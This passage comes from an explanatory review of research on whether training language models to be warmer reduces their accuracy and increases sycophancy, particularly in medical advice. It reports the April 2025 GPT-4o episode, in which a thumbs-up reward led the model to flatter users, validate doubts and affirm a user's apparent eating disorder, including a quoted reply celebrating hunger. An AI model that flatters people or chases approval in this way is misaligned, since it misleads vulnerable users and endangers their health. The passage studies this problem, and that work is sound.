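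This result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is limited. After correction for multiple comparisons, the advantage over ordinary warm training was significant in only one of the four models on direct harmful requests. On a second set of requests, which included attempts to trick the model, it was significant in two. The program that counted refusals also searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it would have counted a reply that apologized and then answered the request.

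Cheung and Yang didn't test medical accuracy or false beliefs. A model could learn to refuse to help a torturer without learning to tell a worried person that they are mistaken. Still, the idea would be easy to try on medical advice. The training examples could show a warm doctor refusing to prescribe an antibiotic to a patient who insists on one.

### When users' approval becomes the reward

These fine-tuning experiments all trained models to imitate warm replies rather than rewarding them for approval. The prediction about agreement with false beliefs concerns models that learn from what users like. The best-known example is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which the company began to withdraw three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, to the point of "validating doubts,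 fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

The news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate feeling hungry and dizzy. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. According to an OpenAI post quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened the influence of the main reward. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had also adjusted the model's default personality. Some testers had sensed the model was slightly off, but trials with users went well and OpenAI released it.

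This is largely what we would expect from the research on doctors, since ChatGPT's users, like patients, often can't check the advice they are rating. But doctors can weigh a bad rating against their training and conscience, whereas the thumbs-up directly changed how the model behaved.

This episode is limited evidence, though. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the thumbs-up reward may not have caused all of the sycophancy. The company's statements describe the model's behavior but don't measure how often it agreed with false beliefs or gave wrong medical advice.

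Shi and colleagues rewarded a model for empathy, as judged by another model. Its empathy score on mental health questions rose from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5, while its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about six points. Its medical exam score rose by two points, and it was only slightly more likely to agree with users' opinions. The experiment was a single run with one small model. A judge scoring empathy may also rate different answers highly than a user who wants to be told they are right.

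### Older models

The two main experiments tested older models than the ones most people ask for advice in December 2026. The Oxford team used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and open models from the same period. Shi and colleagues used somewhat newer models, but the ones they fine-tuned had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models of the time.

More capable models may lose fewer percentage points of accuracy when trained to be warmer because they make fewer mistakes to begin with. On plain questions, warmth training raised GPT-4o's error rate from about 8% to 12%, an increase of four percentage points, or 50% more mistakes. Llama-70b lost slightly more points, but its mistakes rose by only about 20%. If a current model were wrong 2% of the time and warmth training had the same proportional effect as in GPT-4o, its error rate would rise to 3%. A 500-question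 test would probably miss that increase, but if a million people each asked a medical question, 10,000 more of them would get a wrong answer.

Companies also shape their models' personalities with more elaborate methods than either team used. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that these methods may balance warmth and accuracy better, but they expect many developers of companion and counselling apps to keep using simple fine-tuning like their own. The results may therefore be a fairly good guide to those apps, even if the largest companies have solved the problem. Those companies could check whether they have by giving a model the same medical questions before and after its personality training, including some from users who already believe a wrong answer.
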